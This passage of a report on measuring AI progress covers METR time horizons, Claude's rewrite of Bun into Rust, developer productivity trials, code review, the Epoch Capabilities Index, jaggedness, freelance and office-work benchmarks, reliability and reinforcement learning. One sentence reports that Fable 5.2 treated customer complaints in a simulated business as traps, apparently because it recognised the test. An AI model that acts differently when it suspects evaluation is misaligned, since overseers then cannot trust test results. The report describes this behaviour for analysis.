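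Figures from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks that were around 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Naam calculates that estimates in the style of METR's chart would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

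Some of this gap comes from how people measure the tasks. An expert inside a company may need only a tenth of the time that METR's newcomers need, which would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If one request in ten had failed because the instructions were ambiguous, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have fallen from 27 minutes to about eight. Naam did raise OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools, but he had to judge how much to raise it. His comparison is good evidence that real work is harder for models than test tasks, but weaker evidence that models are 30 or 40 times less capable than METR's chart implies.

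### One engineer and half a million lines

In the most impressive software project so far, one engineer directed many copies of a model. Bun is a set of tools for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner began writing it in the language Zig in 2021. In 2026 he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into another language, Rust. The work took 11 days, produced over a million lines of code and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to *The Rustification of Bun*. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year.

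The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main steps. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows over the whole project, in which copies of Claude wrote code and checked each other's work. For the translation itself, four workflows each ran 16 copies in parallel. Copies whose job was to find faults reviewed each change twice. After about two days Claude had translated everything, but none of it would compile. Fixing the roughly 1,600 errors took another 12 hours. Claude then worked on making the new version pass Bun's existing tests.

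Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and reading their output for bugs (quoted in Willison, 2026). When he found a problem, he usually had Claude change the workflow that caused it, which could prevent the same mistake in thousands of other places.

The project suited a model unusually well. The old code specified what the new code should do, so nobody had to decide what to build. Bun's test suite, with a million assertions (single checks that the program behaves as expected), didn't depend on the programming language, so the same tests could run on both versions. Many agents could work at once because the code was already divided into files. A team building a new product has no old version to copy and has to write its tests as it goes, often while the customer's requirements are still changing.

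The tests can't prove that the new version has no bugs, since they only check behaviour that someone thought to test. But it works well enough for heavy use. In July, Willison found traces of the Rust code in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on millions of devices.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a model before its public release. The year of human work is his own estimate, and no team did the same translation by hand. Even if his estimate is several times too high, 11 days would still be very fast. The result shows what an expert can do with a model on a suitable project, but not what the model would have done without Sumner or what someone who didn't know Bun could have achieved.

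### Do engineers work faster with AI?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to save them time.

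AI had relatively little to offer in the trial because the developers already knew their code in detail. Some also had little practice with the tools. Domenic, a participant who works on Google's Chrome browser, had used AI for programming only in weekend projects because his employer restricted which tools he could use at work. The models used in the trial are also now well out of date.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reports an overall speed-up of 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

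These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. If AI helps most with the tasks people refuse to do without it, the experiment missed the largest gains. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

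The difficulty of finding developers willing to work without AI shows that they value the tools. However, the first trial shows that developers can misjudge how much time the tools save them.

A similar gap appears inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks this autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this, too, very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Staff still used AI mainly as an assistant. The two figures measure different things, because a company's progress also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most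 of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had not. The number of code changes that developers saved rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by a total of 140% with interactive agents, and by a total of 180% with autonomous agents.

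Much less of this reached users. Developers with AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) puts the increase in releases at 20% and the increase in code at 741%. In four large app marketplaces, AI led to more new apps but no increase in total use. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so some developers may have adopted an AI tool because they were about to start a busy project. That would exaggerate the increase in coding, but it could hardly explain why releases rose so much less.

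A model can speed up one part of an engineer's job far more than it speeds up the whole job. Suppose a new feature takes ten hours: two to decide what to build, four to write the code, two to review it, and two for testing and release. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, a fourfold speedup, the feature takes seven hours and the engineer can produce 43% more features in the same time. If the AI's code also takes 20% longer to review, the gain falls to 35%.

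Demirer and colleagues estimate how far AI can stand in for human effort, and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This is low, and means that each is of limited use without the other. In the standard economic formula, if AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both equal 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, but multiplying A by ten raises it only to 1.26, and no amount of AI can raise it above 1.26 while human effort stays the same. The equal weights are only for illustration. The estimate describes how people worked with the tools available during the study, so it could change if models take over more of the deciding, reviewing and testing.

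### Review as a bottleneck

Code review is one of the human steps that can delay the rest of the work. Engineers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

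Before the change, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests. If the review shares apply to the whole increase, the company later had 209 pull requests for every earlier 100, and people reviewed about 142 of them. So people reviewed about 60% more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about sixfold, from 11 to 67. Late in the study, the company also began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

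Pull requests written by AI were larger and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance, but the company accepted them as often as others. In METR's study, by contrast, maintainers would have rejected half of the AI-written code. The results probably differ because engineers at the company chose the tasks, corrected the code before submitting it and responded to comments, whereas METR's maintainers judged what the models had produced alone. Weaker checks at the company may also have raised its acceptance rate.

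Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software, particularly when managers have asked for more output. People can meet that request by making changes they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

Review hasn't declined everywhere. In open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests it came mainly from a few people who submit a lot of code.

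AI can help review code as well as write it. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. But the study found no sign that this removed the difficulty of reviewing so much more code. Checking the AI's comments also adds work for reviewers.

### The missing comparison

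None of these studies gives the same real projects to engineers alone, to a model alone and to engineers with a model. METR's tests come closest to comparing a model with an engineer, but they use short, isolated tasks. The trials and workplace studies compare engineers with and without AI, so they measure what the model adds to the engineer.

Hardly anyone has measured how much the engineer adds to the model's work. Researchers could repeat the Bun translation without Sumner, or let a model handle a project's bug reports for a year with nobody to correct it. They would also have to count the faults that users found later, because software that passes every test at release can still be expensive to maintain. If a model alone did as well as a model with an engineer, there would be a strong case that it does the job better, since it is much faster and cheaper. If the engineer still made a large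 difference, a high score on coding tasks would be weak evidence that a company could do without one.

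## How far do the gains extend beyond these three fields?

AI systems are improving at most kinds of work that researchers measure, but from very different levels. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people need. Two months earlier, the best system matched a professional on only about one freelance project in six. Models may have a single general ability that is rising, with some tasks needing more of it than others, or they may be acquiring many separate skills at different rates. Both explanations predict similar benchmark scores, so it is hard to tell which is right.

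### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to measure general ability. Epoch AI calculates it from dozens of benchmarks, with a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score 12%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Above that, the benchmark is saturated, so the index has to rely on harder ones. The calculation estimates the difficulties from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, so nobody sets them by hand.

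Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 173.4, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than GPT-5 after about 15 months, a rate of about 19 points a year, but it is too early to tell whether the latest jump is a one-off.

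When the index was new, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every four months, as it has recently.

Equal steps on the index aren't necessarily equal gains in ability, though. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical method determines the size of a point, so going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on the ECI chart therefore shows that scores are rising steadily as the formula calculates them, but it doesn't show that models are getting more useful at a steady rate.

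### How much does one factor explain?

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, so models that did well on science questions also tended to do well at programming and mathematics.

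The second component was only just distinguishable from random noise. It had positive weights for tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest scorers on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

Rankings on different benchmarks also tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in another field almost as well as it predicts its rank on a second mathematics test.

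These correlations probably exaggerate the role of a single ability. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because both increase with age. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores in the component analysis from the five most similar models, which may have made the models' results look more uniform than they are. Earlier studies disagreed on how many factors explain language models' scores. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

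Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

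That was the position in late 2025. Thezvi reports that a year later, a team of 1,000 Claude agents formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, so the weakness seems to have shrunk. This doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic may have invested in mathematics, or the ability may have improved along with the model's other abilities, and outsiders don't know enough about the training to tell which.

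Even a perfect correlation between scores on different tests would not show that a model is equally good at everything. If three models scored 20%, 35% and 50% at reading clocks and 60%, 75% and 90% on science questions, the correlation would be exactly 1. But if ordinary people scored 90% on the clocks and specialists scored 70% on the science, the best model would be 40 points behind ordinary people on clocks and 20 points ahead of specialists on science. The ECI compares models with each other, so a rising index is good evidence that the gains are broad, but it can't show on how many tasks models have passed the human level.

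### Measuring the unevenness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities compared with people's. The researchers work at Google DeepMind. Their method starts with a list of tasks and a group of people who have attempted each one. For each task i, it converts the model's score x into a number of human standard deviations above or below the human average μ:

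zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The method then limits zᵢ to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one task where machines far outperform people doesn't outweigh the rest. These values form a jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index J. J is zero if the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tests. The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question contest for strong school pupils, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples.

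| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (questions right) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two values of z. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of the contestants in mathematics but behind the average person at puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro improved at both, but more at the puzzles, which narrowed the gap and lowered J.

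The example also shows how hard the index is to interpret. The mathematics baseline consists of pupils who qualified for a difficult contest. Against the general population, the models' lead in mathematics would be much larger and the profile more jagged. The tests also limit how far a model can score above the human average, to 2.50 standard deviations on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that answered everything correctly would therefore still have a J of 0.47, and J may have fallen from 1.50 to 0.91 partly because Gemini had little room left to improve in mathematics. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, puts the best score on ARC-AGI-1 at 98.5% in November 2026, so this pair of tests can no longer reveal much unevenness in the top models.

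Morris and colleagues present these figures only to illustrate the method. A useful profile would need many more tasks, and the choice of tasks would matter a great deal. They suggest choosing tasks by cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as writing and programming, or by what people use AI for. A list of cognitive abilities is short and stable, but an employer can't tell from a low memory score which jobs the model will get wrong. Practical skills are a better guide to that, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them.

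In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues rate questions by how much of each ability they demand, and rate models on the same scales. A model's level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has level 5 for knowledge and level 2 for spatial reasoning, the scales predict that it will fail a question that needs little knowledge but level 4 spatial reasoning, even if its average score is excellent. An ordinary benchmark score mixes these demands, so two models with the same score can have quite different weaknesses.

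### Results on other kinds of work

The table gives recent results outside argument summaries, mathematics and programming. The human comparisons differ so much that the percentages can't be compared with each other.

| Work | AI result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3), September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% in the standard harness, 99.9% in one designed by OpenAI | Testers solve essentially all of them |
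| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3), November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 79% in the standard harness, 97.7% in a developer's harness | As above |
| Computer tasks (OSWorld 2.1), November 2026 | Fable 5.2 finished 55% in full | None with this result |
| Reading analogue clocks, 2026 AI Index | Best model: 50.1% | 90.1% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo), November 2026 | Fable 5.2: 64.9% | None with this result |
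| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index), July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 16.1% at least as good as the professional's work | One professional's accepted work on each project |
| Office tasks (GDPval), December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 70.9% at least as good as the expert's work | Experts in 44 occupations |
| A research organisation's own work, November 2026 | None of six models met the standard | What the organisation expects of an employee |

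### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in a game-like environment without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra has two very different scores because the same model was run in two different harnesses. The standard harness deletes the model's internal reasoning after every move, while OpenAI's harness keeps it.

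The score from the standard harness is better for ranking models, because the harness treats every company's model alike. The 99.9% score is better for comparing Astra with people, who also remember what they have just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, with its memory intact, Astra beat the human benchmark for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment faster than people do.

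ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, says the result doesn't prove general intelligence, because the environments are closed and the same action always has the same effect. By contrast, when a new employee tries to work out what a customer wants, the same action can have different effects.

Another game-based test, EBR-bench, uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve at a hard task with repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), however, concluded in July that they struggle to learn from experience. The models it tested are older than Astra, so they may simply have been weaker. The two tests may also measure different skills, with the first requiring a model to discover a simple rule within one game and EBR-bench requiring it to draw lessons from many long games.

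### Computers and robots

OSWorld tests models on computer desktop tasks, such as changing a document and saving it in a certain place. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 earned 89% with partial credit on version 2.1 but completed only 55% of the tasks in full. If the completed tasks earned full marks, the others earned about three-quarters of theirs on average. Getting most of the way through a task shows more capability than not starting it, but someone who delegates an expense claim wants it submitted, and may take longer to find the missing step than to do the whole claim.

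Robot control provides the best recent evidence for a general ability. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the model improved at controlling physical robots even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

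If that is right, skills learned elsewhere carried over to robotics, as they would in Epoch AI's deep world. However, training on images, simulations or three-dimensional design could have helped, even though it doesn't count as training on robot tasks. The size of the jump isn't evidence for either view, because on a benchmark with a steep slope, a small rise in general ability can turn mostly failure into mostly success.

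Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks a wider set of robot benchmarks. On five of them, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November, after rising from 17% to 25% in the previous year. General-purpose language models now rank first and second on Playground's overall index. The company also reports that the leading system has odds of 104 to 1 of beating π0, an older robot-control model, which corresponds to winning about 99% of comparisons. But beating a weak model doesn't show that a system can complete the tasks, and most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. Playground sells evaluations of such systems, so it has some interest in reporting rapid progress.

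AI systems can also succeed at a complicated robot task and fail at an apparently simple visual one. In the 2026 AI Index, the best model read barely half of the analogue clocks correctly. Later models may well do better, and one focused effort by a developer might be enough to fix this fault, but we would learn little from that about the many other simple tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

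### Paid professional work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work closer to an ordinary job, using 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025) reports a median human completion time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

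At first the best agent automated 2.5% of the freelance projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, nearly twice the 8.3% of the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5's score is based on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators finished. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. thezvi describes a large further gain by Fable 5.2.

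Human professionals would score below 100% on this index. Each project is judged against a professional's work that the client accepted, and a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes do worse. If the two freelancers were equally good and never tied, the second would win half the time. A score of 16% is far enough below that level that the conclusion for July isn't in doubt, but as scores rise, the researchers will need to know how often a second professional passes.

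The index also leaves out work that requires the freelancer to talk to the client. This probably helps the AI systems, since a complete written brief removes the need to ask what the client meant.

AI systems do much better on GDPval, which OpenAI built from office tasks in 44 occupations, again with a professional's work as the standard. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the expert on 70.9% of tasks in December 2025, up from 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. At that time, the leading agent on the Remote Labor Index was still automating only a few per cent of projects.

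Both figures can be right because the tasks differ. GDPval's tasks are well specified, and many of them call for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Freelance projects often need video, sound or a 3D model, so the agent has to operate specialist software and notice whether the result looks right. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was still flawed. Any claim that AI does professional work as well as people therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

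OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra. This figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure how close the new model is to a consultant.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI is a small research organisation whose standards may be unusually high, and its tasks are only a sample of office work. Still, the result is useful because Epoch AI chose tasks it needed done rather than ones that would be easy to mark.

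The ranking of the leading models also varies by task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came top overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering. Each field has fewer than 20 tasks on average, so a few unlucky failures could greatly change a model's score in that field. In a simulated vending-machine business, Fable 5.2 did worse than expected for a model with a record ECI score. It paid 40% more for its stock and treated customers' complaints as traps, apparently because it recognised the test. Such behaviour would lose a business money whatever the cause, but it may reflect suspicion more than lack of ability.

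A single general ability can't explain these changes in ranking. If models differed in only one ability, the more capable model would do better at every task, apart from chance and differences in the harness. Both accounts therefore seem partly right. A common factor explains why new models improve at so many things, but the best model overall can still be a poor choice for a particular job because some skills are separate.

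### Getting it right every time

Most of these figures come from one attempt at each task, or an average over attempts. An employer often needs to know a model's reliability, or how regularly it succeeds, which can be much lower than its peak ability. If a model has an 80% chance of success on a task and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time.

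Few published results show whether a system answers the same question correctly every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives one such result for AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial and other analysis with real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

This figure implies that the average score for a single attempt is between 62.5% and 91%. The average would be 62.5% if the model always answered the same 62.5% of questions correctly and always failed the rest. It would be 91% if every question had the same chance of success, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. An analyst could learn which questions to handle personally in the first case, where the failures are predictable, but not in the second, where every answer has a 9% chance of being wrong.

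Small error rates matter more in long assignments. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a submission scores zero on the main measure if it contains a material factual error, such as an invented citation. Suppose an assignment involves 20 facts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the model will get all 20 right in only 36% of cases, although its average score would be 95% on a test that gave partial credit.

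Fowler and colleagues argue the opposite, that a single run understates what models can do, partly because models fail on different questions. They estimate that even with only one answer from each model, always choosing a correct answer when there is one would remove 54% of the best model's errors. This also supports the idea that models have separate strengths, since choosing among models with the same strengths and weaknesses would help much less.

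The two complaints are compatible, because peak ability is useful only where something like a proof checker can identify the correct answer. Most of the freelance projects have nothing comparable. The Remote Labor Index tried AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. Judges that lenient would accept much of the work that a client would reject. For jobs of this kind, a model's reliability on a single attempt is a better guide to its usefulness than its peak ability.

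## Why are the gains uneven?

The leading explanation is that AI systems improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. This probably accounts for much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without asking people to judge them. But it can't be the whole explanation. A program can easily check whether a model has read a clock correctly, yet the best model in the 2026 AI Index misread about half the clocks it was shown. And in one experiment, a small model improved at mathematics almost as much from training on ordinary chat, with no answer key, as it did from training on mathematics.

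### Training on answers that a computer can check

AI companies first train a model on text, and then have it work through thousands of problems so that it learns which methods lead to right answers. Metz (2026) explains in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that this second step works well in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong and code passes or fails a test, but less well in creative writing or philosophy.

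Researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward is a training signal that an automatic check computes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists checks such as running a program's tests, passing a proof to Lean and recording who won a game. A typical round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
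3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers that scored above the average become more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison within a group comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its group-relative advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

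Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first answer and lowers it for the other three. (The exact values depend on how the software calculates the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The other common convention gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

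Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If one answer in 16 passed, its advantage would be 3.87. But if every answer fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve sometimes.

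The check usually covers only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that such rewards don't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer or even affects it. Tests for programs are even less reliable, because a faulty program can pass a short list of tests. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to pick the best of several answers, gives this as one reason its models improved more in mathematics than in programming. This supports the leading explanation, since the field with the more reliable check improved more.

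### Training on summaries

No program can decide whether a summary of a debate is right. Developers instead often show people pairs of texts, ask which they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each text a score s. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer text A to text B is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% probability. These scores can replace the ones and zeros in the group-relative formula, so developers can use the same training method for proofs and summaries. But the quality of the signal differs, because a reward model learns from what its human judges noticed. A judge who hasn't read all the arguments can't notice that one is missing.

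Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, provide evidence about what reward models favour. They collected 1,039 short human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models from different companies then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in a debate substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of 100 test pairs.

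In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the excess, while the nine human writers also discussed advertising, cultural differences and religious purification. Models produced far more variety when asked for it, but a typical model still covered only about half of the distinct human arguments.

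Newspaper editors had invited the human writers, presumably to get different views, so a random group of people might have been less varied. But their selection can't explain the whole gap. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting arguments were unique. Even when Kim and colleagues gave a model each writer's main argument, background and tone, only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique on average.

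Kim and colleagues also compared 550 pairs of human and machine-written essays from 140 debates, with both essays in a pair making the same main argument. Two reward models trained on human preferences, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, scored the machine-written side higher in every debate. When they scored only a statement of the main argument, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the machine-written side higher in 84.3% of debates and ArmoRM in 77.5%. A reward model for creative writing showed no significant difference between the two sides. Among human essays, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored common arguments higher than unique ones in 74.7% of debates, and ArmoRM did so in 67.0%.

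Such a signal could teach a model to write fluently but leave arguments out. Suppose one summary of a consultation covers nine of ten arguments in awkward prose, and another covers seven fluently but omits the three strangest. If the reward model scores the fluent one higher, that summary gets the positive advantage, and training makes similar omissions more likely. This would fit the finding that human summaries contain more of the important content, while the best models' summaries are more coherent.

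However, the link is an inference. Kim and colleagues studied essays rather than summaries and did not train a model on these preferences. They suggest only that training for broadly acceptable answers may explain the lack of variety. Automatic judges also don't always favour machine prose. In Liu and colleagues' study of summaries, model judges that rated content separately from style preferred the human versions.

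### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Training on checkable problems would make a model's abilities more uneven if it improved performance only on those problems. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested over 20 models and found that most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains into other fields.

They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In the other, it received rewards for correct answers. The table shows its scores before and after training.

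| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Training by imitation damaged some of the model's other abilities, while reinforcement learning preserved or improved them. But the gains from reinforcement learning were smaller outside mathematics and almost disappeared for following instructions. Some of the gains may also come from learning to present answers properly. The model's score on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which seems too large an increase to come from better reasoning alone.

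Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the leading explanation more directly. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, with an automatic checker scoring its answers. Another was trained on open-ended chat, with scores from a reward model that was never given a correct answer.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics with a checker | Chat with a reward model |
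|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

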